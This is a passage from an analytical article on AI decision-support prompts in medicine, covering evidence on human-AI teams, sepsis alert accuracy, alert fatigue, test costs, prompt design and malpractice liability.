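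This result warrants caution, partly because Behzad and colleagues had reported that *any* information about performance improved decisions compared with none, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim about overall accuracy. The benefit on confident errors is also odd. Only eight of the 40 predictions were wrong, and the researchers chose four of those to have misleadingly high confidence scores. They also made sure that when the confidence score was above 80%, the accuracy for similar people was too, so on those four predictions both numbers gave participants reason to trust a wrong answer. The accuracy figure may have seemed less certain than the confidence score, but that would be specific to these numbers and might not apply to another tool.

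After every guess, participants also learned whether they had been right. Physicians seldom get such quick feedback, and some never find out what happened to a patient. If people learn when to trust a tool mainly through experience with it, as Gurney and colleagues suggest, the same display could work less well in an emergency department.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), an earlier study, suggests why this kind of information might help. The researchers told participants where an AI tended to fail on three non-medical tasks. Accuracy rose on fake reviews and bird pictures but not on satellite images, where people already caught the AI's errors without the descriptions. The researchers had expected participants to correct more of the failures they were warned about, but the more consistent effect was that participants trusted the AI more on everything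 else. Much of the gain therefore came from reducing under-reliance, which a design that only discourages people from copying the AI would not do.

### What if the doctor makes the AI worse?

All these designs assume that the clinician's judgement is worth protecting. If the AI alone is more accurate than the clinician using it, hiding its answer to keep the clinician thinking means fewer patients are diagnosed correctly.

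In the eardrum experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 64% alone to 75% with the AI, but it would have reached 86% if they had always copied the AI's top diagnosis. If the AI had suggested a further test instead of a diagnosis, that test would have needed to raise accuracy by 11 points to match what participants achieved when they saw the diagnosis, and by 22 points to match the AI's own accuracy. The AI was fictitious, but the calculation would be the same for a real tool of equal accuracy.

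In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in medicine and many other fields. They measured performance differences in standard deviations, so 0.5 means performance was better by half the usual spread between scores. Their later meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies.

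| Humans with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever was better alone, human or AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. (This comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, because picking the better performer after seeing the scores also selects for good luck.) In the 2024 analysis, the result depended on which was more accurate alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when the human was more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

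Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the software. In one bird identification experiment, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people could spot only 55% of the fakes, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

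In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, an opinion essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that language models already outperform physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, selecting tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Once AI is consistently better at such a task, they argue, a doctor who checks its work will tend to make the results worse. They cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

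In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel explains the reasoning with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, which would make ten errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who caught all ten would still do net harm if she wrongly overruled more than ten of the 9,990 correct answers, or about one in 1,000. If the AI were right only 80% of the time, a doctor who caught 500 of its 2,000 errors would do net good as long as she wrongly overruled fewer than 500 of its 8,000 correct answers, or about 6%.

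The argument also applies to next-step prompts. If software is better than physicians at selecting tests, a physician who accepts some suggestions and rejects others may order a worse set of tests than the software proposed.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes *JAMA*, disagrees with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies the essay relies on are simulations (Landymore, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming Doctors*, 2026). He also told Axios that he doesn't consider performing a diagnostic test to be the practice of medicine in itself (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim that AI outperforms doctors unproven. Both sides have something at stake. The AMA represents doctors, while Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary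 care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The objection about simulations is serious because, as the essay acknowledges, few of the studies took place in real care. Microsoft's comparison, for example, used published puzzles. The few studies in real care are limited. In a 2023 trial, patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, but adjusting one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosing a patient.

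A study published in *Science* in April 2026 came closer to ordinary diagnosis. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients at three points between triage and admission, and it outperformed two experienced physicians with the same information. So the AI's advantage isn't limited to tidy published puzzles. The model still worked from text that clinicians had written after seeing the patient, and nobody treated a patient based on its output alone. The researchers said their findings don't support replacing doctors.

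In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji (2026) raises a different objection, that doing better on measurable steps, such as choosing tests, doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which the tool improved records of diagnosis and treatment but didn't reduce treatment failures. This is a good reason to distrust scores on written cases, but it doesn't favour the doctor over the software. The clinicians in Kenya worked with the AI, so the trial can't show how either would have done alone.

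Emanuel and his co-authors are right that a human check does not automatically add value, and the two meta-analyses support them on average. But their conclusion holds only for tasks that the AI does better than clinicians, and referral may not be one of them. The models that diagnosed best on Chen and colleagues' benchmark were barely better than chance at choosing which patients to refer, so a clinician would lose little by overruling their referral advice.

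### Choosing what to show

Suggesting a test without giving the algorithm's diagnosis is safest when the test is much more accurate than the algorithm and the result arrives in time. An echocardiogram meets both conditions for most patients with a suspected weak heart. Once the physician has the scan, she loses little by not having seen the ECG model's prediction.

Early sepsis is different because a blood culture takes hours and the patient may need antibiotics before the result is back. If the software can estimate the risk well, hiding the estimate leaves the clinician to decide with less information. SepsisLab shows its forecast next to the suggested tests, so clinicians can use the forecast but are more likely to copy it than if it were hidden.

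The best evidence for asking clinicians to give their own opinion first comes from physicians working on written cases, who did better when they answered and then consulted the AI than they had without it. Everett and colleagues found no evidence that this order works better than showing the AI's analysis first. Evidence from veterinary radiologists suggests asking for a first opinion only on tasks where the clinician is at least as accurate as the software, because doing so reduces agreement with both good and bad advice. Accuracy figures for similar patients would be useful whether the clinician or the software is more accurate, but the evidence for them comes from people guessing incomes.

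Dividing the work between clinicians and software also looks promising. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when each handled a different part of the task. A prompt to order a test divides the work this way, because the software picks the test and the clinician interprets the result. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of the experiments may explain such associations. AI agents also extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

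Choosing whether a tool should give an answer or suggest a next step is hardest when its users are trainees. They tend to follow wrong advice most readily, but they often know least without it, so withholding a good answer may harm their decisions more than a consultant's. Suggesting a test helps a trainee only if she can interpret the result or someone more experienced does it for her, as a cardiologist usually does with an echocardiogram.

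## What do prompts cost in attention, tests and specialist time?

A clinician has to read every prompt, including the wrong ones, and each prompt she follows also uses a test or a specialist's time. If a clinic ran a tool with a sensitivity of 72.4% and a specificity of 89.1% on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom had the condition, the tool would issue about 14 correct prompts and 107 false ones. If 100 of the 1,000 had the condition, it would issue about 72 correct prompts and 98 false ones. The number of false prompts is similar because most patients in both cases don't have the condition, but in the first case a clinician would read more than seven false prompts for each correct one.

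The cost of finding a patient differs just as much. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) put the price of an echocardiogram at $1,801 in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. If every prompt led to a scan at that price, the first clinic would spend about $15,000 on scans for each patient it found, and the second about $4,200. The added cost would be lower in practice, since some of these patients would have had a scan anyway.

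### Moving the threshold

The table shows how many false prompts a higher threshold avoids and how many more patients it misses in the clinic with 20 affected patients. It assumes that the scores of sick and healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width, which real scores only approximate.

| Specificity | Sick patients flagged | Sick patients missed | False prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8.2 | 11.8 | 20 |
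| 95% | 11.4 | 8.6 | 49 |
| 89.1% | 14.5 | 5.5 | 107 |
| 80% | 16.8 | 3.2 | 196 |

Each step down in the setting finds more patients but adds more false prompts per extra patient than the step before. Going from 98% to 95% adds about nine false prompts for every extra patient found, going from 95% to 89.1% adds 19, and going from 89.1% to 80% adds 39. Of these four settings, a clinic willing to accept 20 false prompts per extra patient would choose 89.1%. The acceptable number depends on what the prompt asks for, and is far higher for repeating a cheap blood test than for an hour with a cardiologist.

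### The Epic sepsis alert

In the examples so far, each patient has produced at most one prompt. But Epic's sepsis module recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times. This is the module whose alerts the six clinicians in the sepsis interviews ignored.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalised patients. It flagged 18% of them but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a positive predictive value of 12%, so about seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise (Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis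 prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

Even a correct alert is of little use if doctors already suspect the condition. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 hospitalised adults, which suggested that the model relied partly on information that enters the record only after clinicians suspect sepsis. This fits the interviewees' complaint that the alerts came late.

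In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using the threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
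|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per score followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The last two rows measure the same alerts in different ways. The percentage counts each patient once, no matter how many times her score passes the threshold. The bottom row counts every high score and treats it as correct only if sepsis begins within 12 hours. A patient whose score stays high for a day before she develops sepsis has 96 high scores, and 48 of them count as correct. If the software sent an alert for every high score, the bottom row would be closer to what a nurse experiences.

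*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap for the second version. The positive predictive value was 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The researchers thought clinicians probably couldn't sustain that. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after each alert. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

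The second version is clearly better than the first, which had positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. However, the model was already issuing alerts during the study, and the definition of sepsis depended partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to place those orders, the orders could have contributed to the alert being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

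A hospital can't estimate its own alert burden from another's results. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, but a larger share of its alerts were correct than at Michigan because the model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the model's second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Do clinicians stop paying attention?

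Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts as their number, or the share of false ones, grows. The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, is a poor measure of it. If 88% of alerts are false, as with the first Epic model, a clinician who dismissed exactly those alerts would have an override rate of 88% and make no mistakes. Better evidence of fatigue would be that clinicians dismiss a larger share of correct alerts as the total number of alerts rises. The sepsis validations counted alerts but did not measure how clinicians responded to them.

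*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* evaluation of Shaked, a tool built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the share of clinicians using the tool fell from 68% to 30%. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%.

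If the odds kept falling at that rate, a doctor who opened the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and workload. That is plausible, but doctors may also have fewer new patients to assess late in a shift, and the drop over four weeks could be the novelty wearing off. The doctors had to open the tool themselves, so the study shows how people stop using optional software, which may differ from how they come to ignore alerts. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that doctors kept using the tool where they found it most helpful.

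### Follow-up work in EAGLE

In EAGLE, clinicians complained about the emails even though they received few. The algorithm flagged 692 patients in the group whose clinicians received the results. If half of the 120 teams were in that group, each team received an average of about a dozen positive results in eight months, apart from reminders. Most complaints that Barry and colleagues recorded were about when the emails came, who received them and what the clinician then had to do.

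An email could arrive days after the patient had gone home. One clinician said that if the patient were in the room, she could just order the scan. Otherwise, she had "an extra half an hour phone call in the day". If every flag took that long, clinicians would spend about 30 hours for every 1,000 patients screened, or six hours for each of the five extra diagnoses. Another clinician disliked the idea of ringing someone unexpectedly to say "I think you might have heart failure" because a computer had said so. Some worried that patients would ask why their doctor hadn't noticed the problem.

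The emails always went to the patient's primary care clinician, even when a hospital or emergency department had ordered the ECG. Some recipients didn't know whether the follow-up was their job. Others had patients who were already under a cardiologist's care or waiting for surgery, and had to either ignore the message or tell a colleague something the colleague probably knew. Security rules, regulation and technical barriers had kept the emails outside the record system, so clinicians also had to find the patient's chart separately. The reminders made it hard for clinicians to tell which results they had already dealt with.

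The themes were much the same in the teams that had followed the emails most and least, so the extra work may not explain why some teams ordered more scans than others. However, 29 clinicians are too few to rule out that explanation.

### One test leads to another

A suggested test can lead to more tests and treatment. In Thao and colleagues' model, a flag leads to an echocardiogram. If that shows a low ejection fraction, the patient has further evaluation, such as a $2,477 scan of blood flow to the heart muscle, followed by drugs costing $2,188 a year. These steps are reasonable for a patient who has the condition, but a scan can also reveal something unrelated that needs checking. If each test had a 20% chance of leading to another, 100 prompted tests would lead to about 25 more. Some doctors also order tests partly because they fear being sued.

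Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, had expected AI to reduce the number of chest CT scans. They showed 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments 20 chest X-rays online, ten of which showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. For each X-ray, the doctors gave an opinion, saw the marks from a commercial AI system, and said whether they would order a CT. The share of answers in favour of a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

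Much of that rise may come from the questionnaire. Before seeing the AI's marks, doctors could answer that the lung had collapsed, that it had not, or that they were unsure and would order a CT. A doctor who was confident of a collapse could not request a CT, so the researchers counted her as not wanting one. The later question let her request one, which probably explains part of the increase for obvious collapses, from 2.2% to 30.0%. About 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other, and without them the overall rise was from 11.5% to 16.7%.

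After seeing the AI's marks, doctors added a CT in 966 answers and dropped one in only 105, so CT requests rose overall. The researchers nevertheless describe the AI as redirecting CT use rather than reducing it, because most of the new orders were for patients with a collapsed lung. The benefit was clearest for subtle collapses. Doctors recognised 54.8% of these on their own, and after seeing the marks they had either recognised the collapse or requested a CT in 85.0% of cases.

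Half of the X-rays showed a collapse, far more than in an ordinary emergency department. Among patients without one, CT requests rose by 5.7 percentage points. If 10 of 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, the same percentage-point rises in each group would mean about 56 extra scans for patients without a collapse and three for those with one. Excluding the contradictory answers, the rise among patients without a collapse was only 0.3 points, or about three extra scans, so the estimate of waste depends almost entirely on how one treats those answers. The AI was right about every X-ray, so the study doesn't show how many extra scans its errors would cause.

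Cırıl and colleagues compare their results with two studies of software meant to limit CT orders. In the first, EmbED, CT use fell by 6% to 10% among doctors who had ordered the most scans and rose slightly among those who had ordered the fewest. NEJM Journal Watch notes that EmbED compared orders before and after the software was introduced, without randomisation. Doctors with unusually high or low rates in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next, so the same pattern could have appeared without the software.

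The second study, *Decision support for computed tomography in the emergency department* (Andruchow, Grigat and colleagues, 2021), was a randomised trial with 225 emergency physicians in Calgary. It found no significant change in CT scans for head injuries or suspected blood clots in the lung. The software was optional, and the physicians used it for only 38% of eligible head injuries and 45% of suspected clots. They were also already selective about scanning, since 17.7% of their scans for clots found one, almost three times the rate in a large US study.

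Decision support that appears without a clinician requesting it has had mixed results. *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019), a trial with 3,511 healthcare providers, found that showing an alert when a provider ordered a probably inappropriate scan reduced orders for such scans. *Effect of Clinical Decision Support on Diagnostic Imaging for Pediatric Appendicitis* (Kharbanda, Vazquez-Benitez and colleagues, 2021) found no overall reduction in CT or ultrasound for children across 17 emergency departments. A tool that suggests tests has a different purpose from one that questions them, so these trials are better evidence of whether doctors respond to software than of how many extra tests a prompt will cause.

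### The price of EAGLE's extra diagnoses

More tests can still be good value if they prevent enough illness. Thao and colleagues combined EAGLE's results with a simulation of patients' remaining lives. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health. On average, the AI added $386 in lifetime costs and 0.0139 QALYs per patient, or about five days in full health. This is $27,858 per QALY, well below the $100,000 the researchers considered acceptable.

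The immediate costs are a small part of the $386. The researchers assumed that the algorithm costs $50 per patient, and the additional echocardiograms come to about $18. Most of the rest is for drugs and other care over the patient's remaining life. The listed costs don't include the time a clinician spends reading the email and phoning the patient.

Several other assumptions affect the result. The main analysis assumes that every diagnosed patient receives treatment, which is close to the 95.3% who received at least one prescription in the trial. It also assumes that echocardiograms never miss a low ejection fraction and never find anything unrelated, which excludes some follow-up tests. Scans found a low ejection fraction in only about 22% of the flagged patients who had one, but the model assumes a rate of 33.8% among those who weren't scanned, which makes failing to scan look more harmful.

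The cost per QALY also varies with age and setting. It is $13,007 for people aged 20 and $36,213 for people aged 80. For outpatients it is $1,651, because the AI adds only $10 to lifetime costs. That is less than the algorithm's $50 fee, so the estimate depends on savings elsewhere. If the fee were $100, the outpatient cost per QALY would rise to about $10,000.

The average benefit of 0.0139 QALYs is hard to reconcile with another result from the same model. When Thao and colleagues limited the analysis to patients who had a low ejection fraction, the AI added about 0.05 QALYs per patient. Patients with normal hearts gain nothing from the tool in this model, so the overall average could reach 0.0139 only if more than a quarter of all patients had the condition. In EAGLE, clinicians diagnosed an ejection fraction of 40% or less, the model's cutoff, in under 1% of patients. If the average benefit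 is smaller than 0.0139 QALYs, the cost per QALY is higher than the reported $27,858, and the program's value is less certain than it appears from that figure.

### When the clinic is full

Extra funding doesn't immediately create more appointments. Suppose a cardiology clinic can see 40 new patients a week and receives 38 referrals, and prompts add five more. The queue grows by three patients a week, so after a year 156 people are waiting, nearly four weeks' work. An urgent patient waits behind them unless someone sorts the referrals by urgency. Clinicians in EAGLE feared that prompted echocardiograms would similarly delay patients who needed one sooner.

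The trials suggest that a single tool adds only modest demand. EAGLE's emails led to about seven extra scans per 1,000 patients. In the Taiwan trial, the alert group had about 36 more cardiology consultations over seven months than it would have had at the control group's rate. A clinic with some spare capacity could absorb either increase. But each trial tested only one tool, and hospitals may run many at once.

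Mayo Clinic avoided the problem in its palliative care trial by sending the specialists only 12 names a day, the number they could handle. But with a fixed number, the threshold for review changes from day to day. On a busy day, the thirteenth patient gets no review even if she is sicker than someone who made the list the day before.

Another option is electronic consultation, in which the clinician sends a written question with the patient's records and the specialist replies without an appointment. Suppose specialists receive all 121 prompts from the clinic with 20 affected patients. Appointments of half an hour each would take about 60 hours, while written replies at ten minutes each would take about 20. Specialists will still want to see some of the patients, and if they ask to see more than two-thirds, the written replies no longer save time. The saving is therefore largest when the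 record contains enough to settle the question, as a clear ECG and a recent echocardiogram might. Clinicians could also ask more questions, since asking becomes easier.

Claims that AI itself shortens waits for specialists need checking. Shaked's developers said it had cut waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). In the four-week comparison that Yesil describes, consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077), and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Only the 9.4-minute figure comes with a comparison group, and the two figures may cover different periods and parts of the process.

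### Designing the prompt

Whoever ordered the original test is the obvious person to receive a prompt, since she knows why she ordered it and may still have the patient with her, but EAGLE's emails often went to someone else. A hospital can also have another person check the prompts first. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an alert that interrupts a nurse and leads clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick meeting about the child. Having a nurse check the alerts can spare doctors some false alarms, but the nurse has to deal with all of them.

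Prompts that interrupt clinicians take their attention away from other work. According to *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation*, a review of 70 studies found that decision support succeeded more often when it appeared automatically, at the time of the decision, and gave a recommendation instead of an assessment. This favours suggesting a test over showing only a risk score. But the review defined success as changing what clinicians did, and a tool with many false prompts can change their practice for the worse.

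A clinic could use two thresholds, a higher one for interrupting clinicians and a lower one for adding patients to a list that someone reviews once a day. In the threshold table, a tool set to 98% specificity would interrupt clinicians 28 times per 1,000 patients, and about eight of those prompts would be correct. A second threshold at 89.1% specificity would put about 93 more patients on the daily list. Six of them would have the condition, so this works only if a day's delay does little harm.

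Filling in the order ahead of time saves work for clinicians who agree with the prompt. One clinician in EAGLE liked the idea of having "all the nuts and bolts" done for her while she still pressed the button. A pre-filled order also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, and the palliative care trial with default referrals shows how strong that effect can be. Pre-filling is probably worthwhile when a test is cheap and usually warranted. But if 107 of 121 prompts are false and each leads to an $1,801 scan, clinicians who accept pre-filled orders in haste could run up a large bill.

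Asking clinicians to give a reason when they decline has a similar effect, because ordering the test may be quicker than explaining. If typing a reason took 30 seconds, declining all 107 false prompts would take less than an hour per 1,000 patients, and choosing from a short menu of common reasons would be quicker. EAGLE's clinicians found the reminders that followed an unanswered email more irritating. Reasons are worth collecting only if someone uses them to improve the tool. For instance, if clinicians keep entering "known heart disease", the developers could stop the tool from sending prompts about those patients.

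## Who is responsible when a prompt is followed or ignored?

A clinician who dismisses a prompt may avoid an unnecessary test, but if the patient later comes to harm, she may have to defend that decision in court. The usual claim is negligence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and injured them as a result.

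A doctor owes a duty of care to anyone she treats, so the duty itself is rarely in dispute. Whether she breached it depends on the standard of care, which is what a competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. A reasonable decision can meet this standard even if it turns out badly. Courts once tied the standard closely to customary practice, but they now also consider the resources the doctor had and what she could have known, which arguably includes a prompt on her screen.

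American juries usually decide whether a doctor breached the standard of care, after hearing from experts hired by each side. German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

### Four cases

Suppose the ECG tool flags the breathless 68-year-old and suggests an echocardiogram. If her physician orders the scan and it shows a low ejection fraction, treatment can start and she has little to sue over. The physician still has to act on the result, since an unread report could lead to the same harm as no scan.

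The greatest legal risk comes from ignoring a correct prompt. Suppose the physician dismisses the prompt and the woman returns three weeks later with severe heart failure. An expert would ask whether a competent physician would have ordered the scan, given her swollen ankles and the 62% chance that the prompt was correct. If she'd had a normal scan the month before, declining could have been reasonable. The woman would also have to show that following the prompt would have prevented the harm. If the first available appointment was four weeks away, a routine scan would have come too late, although her lawyer could argue that the physician should have asked for an urgent one.

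If the prompt is wrong and the physician follows it, the woman has an unnecessary scan. A negligence claim requires an injury, and an ultrasound rarely causes one. A biopsy can, in which case the dispute would be about whether ordering it was reasonable at the time. The physician faces more legal risk if she concentrates on the heart and leaves a pneumonia untreated. The claim would then be about the fever she overlooked, and the software's suggestion of a heart scan would be a poor defense.

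A physician who ignores a wrong prompt to order a scan spares the patient that scan, but her decision will not come before a court. She could correctly decline 100 prompts without any legal benefit and then be sued for declining the next one.

### A refusal on the record

Decision support may let a patient's lawyer show that software suggested a test at 10:14 and the doctor dismissed the message at 10:15, rather than having to argue that the doctor should have thought of the test. Lawyers can obtain such records through discovery, the stage before an American trial when each side can demand documents from the other. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI and stress among radiologists, notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images.

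The record can mislead because it concerns one patient whose outcome everyone now knows. Jurors see only the prompt that was right, but in the clinic where 107 of 121 prompts were false, the physician had good reason to doubt each of them.

A written reason makes the record more useful to the doctor. An expert can assess a reason such as "Echocardiogram normal last month", but a blank field could mean the doctor never read the message. This supports using the short menu of reasons described earlier, despite the time it takes.

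### What mock jurors decided

In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, mainly at Brown University, tested how people judge a radiologist who misses something that AI has flagged. In one scenario, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

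The researchers randomly assigned 652 people to versions of the first case and 682 to versions of the second. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each group who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
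| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the finding, the share of participants siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher in the bleed case and 13.5 points higher in the cancer case than in the groups not told of any AI. When the AI had also missed the finding, the radiologist fared about as well as in those groups. A clinician therefore can't count on the absence of an AI flag as a defence. It did help in the bleed case when participants learned that only 1% of the scans the AI left unflagged contained a bleed.

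For the flagged scans, one group of participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false. This lowered the share siding with the patient by 24 percentage points in the bleed case. The share fell by less than 6 points in the cancer case, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

It isn't obvious that this error rate should have helped the radiologist. If half of the flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. Participants may instead have taken the figure as a general reminder that software makes mistakes. Bernstein and colleagues similarly suggest that learning that the AI was imperfect made people less inclined to blame the radiologist for an error of perception.

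The error rate a jury hears could also affect its decision. Among the breathless emergency patients, 38% of the ECG tool's flags were false, but 88% would be false for a similar tool in the clinic with few affected patients. A hospital that wants to defend its doctors with such a figure would need to measure its own rate.

### Reading the scan twice

In a 2026 study in *Nature Health*, the same team tested whether a different way of working would protect the radiologist, again using the case of the missed brain bleed. A 50-year-old patient arrived with signs of a stroke, and a doctor ordered a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a bleed worse. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible damage.

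For half of the 282 participants, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. For the others, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 people in the single-reading group sided with the patient (74.7%), compared with 74 of 140 in the double-reading group (52.9%). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the single-reading group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the figure calculated from the counts is 41%.

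When the radiologist did a double reading, participants judged the radiologist roughly as earlier participants had judged one who worked without AI. The radiologist was just as wrong, so participants must have been responding to the care that went into the decision. A physician who writes down her own assessment before opening a prompt, then reconsiders it, might get similar credit. But this step takes time, and it reduced veterinary radiologists' agreement with both good and bad advice, so it could make her easier to defend without making her more accurate. The researchers did not test whether double reading helps when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

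### Does it matter what the AI recommended?

Tacconelli and colleagues studied a treatment decision rather than a missed finding. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

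| AI advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. When the advice was unusual, they rated the two about equally reasonable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 American adults. Neither experiment supports legal scholars' worry that the law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

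However, the doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave an unusual one, so comparing the first two rows doesn't separate the effect of disagreeing with the AI from the effect of the dose. Comparing the first row with the third isolates the disagreement better, because Ella gets the standard dose in both. In that comparison, US adults rated the doctor who disagreed with the AI 0.42 points lower, and German adults 0.30 points lower. The difference among the 248 German physicians was 0.24 points and could be due to chance. On average, every group still rated every decision above the midpoint of the scale, including the decision to reject standard advice.

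If the pattern extends to tests, a clinician would be most exposed to liability when she declines a prompt for a test that guidelines already recommend. She would have more freedom to decline a prompt for an unusual test.

### Outside the mock courtroom

The percentages in these studies don't measure a doctor's chances of losing a case. Participants read a short description and answered questions online, whereas a real jury hears experts contradict each other, sees the doctor testify and has to reach a verdict together. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but jurors' attitudes can still matter because lawyers presumably settle partly based on what they expect a jury to do.

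The scenarios also began with an injured patient, so they can't show how often a declined prompt leads to an injury or how often an injured patient sues. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is one of the hardest things to prove about a late diagnosis. None of the scenarios involved a prompt to order a test. A radiologist who reports a scan as normal has reached a conclusion about what it shows, but a doctor who declines to order a scan may only have judged something else more urgent.

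### Tests ordered from fear of being sued

Doctors may respond to these risks by ordering tests they don't think the patient needs. A small experiment from Brown suggests that a permanent record of the AI's advice encourages this. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, they saw results from a fictitious AI that wrongly marked eight healthy patients as abnormal.

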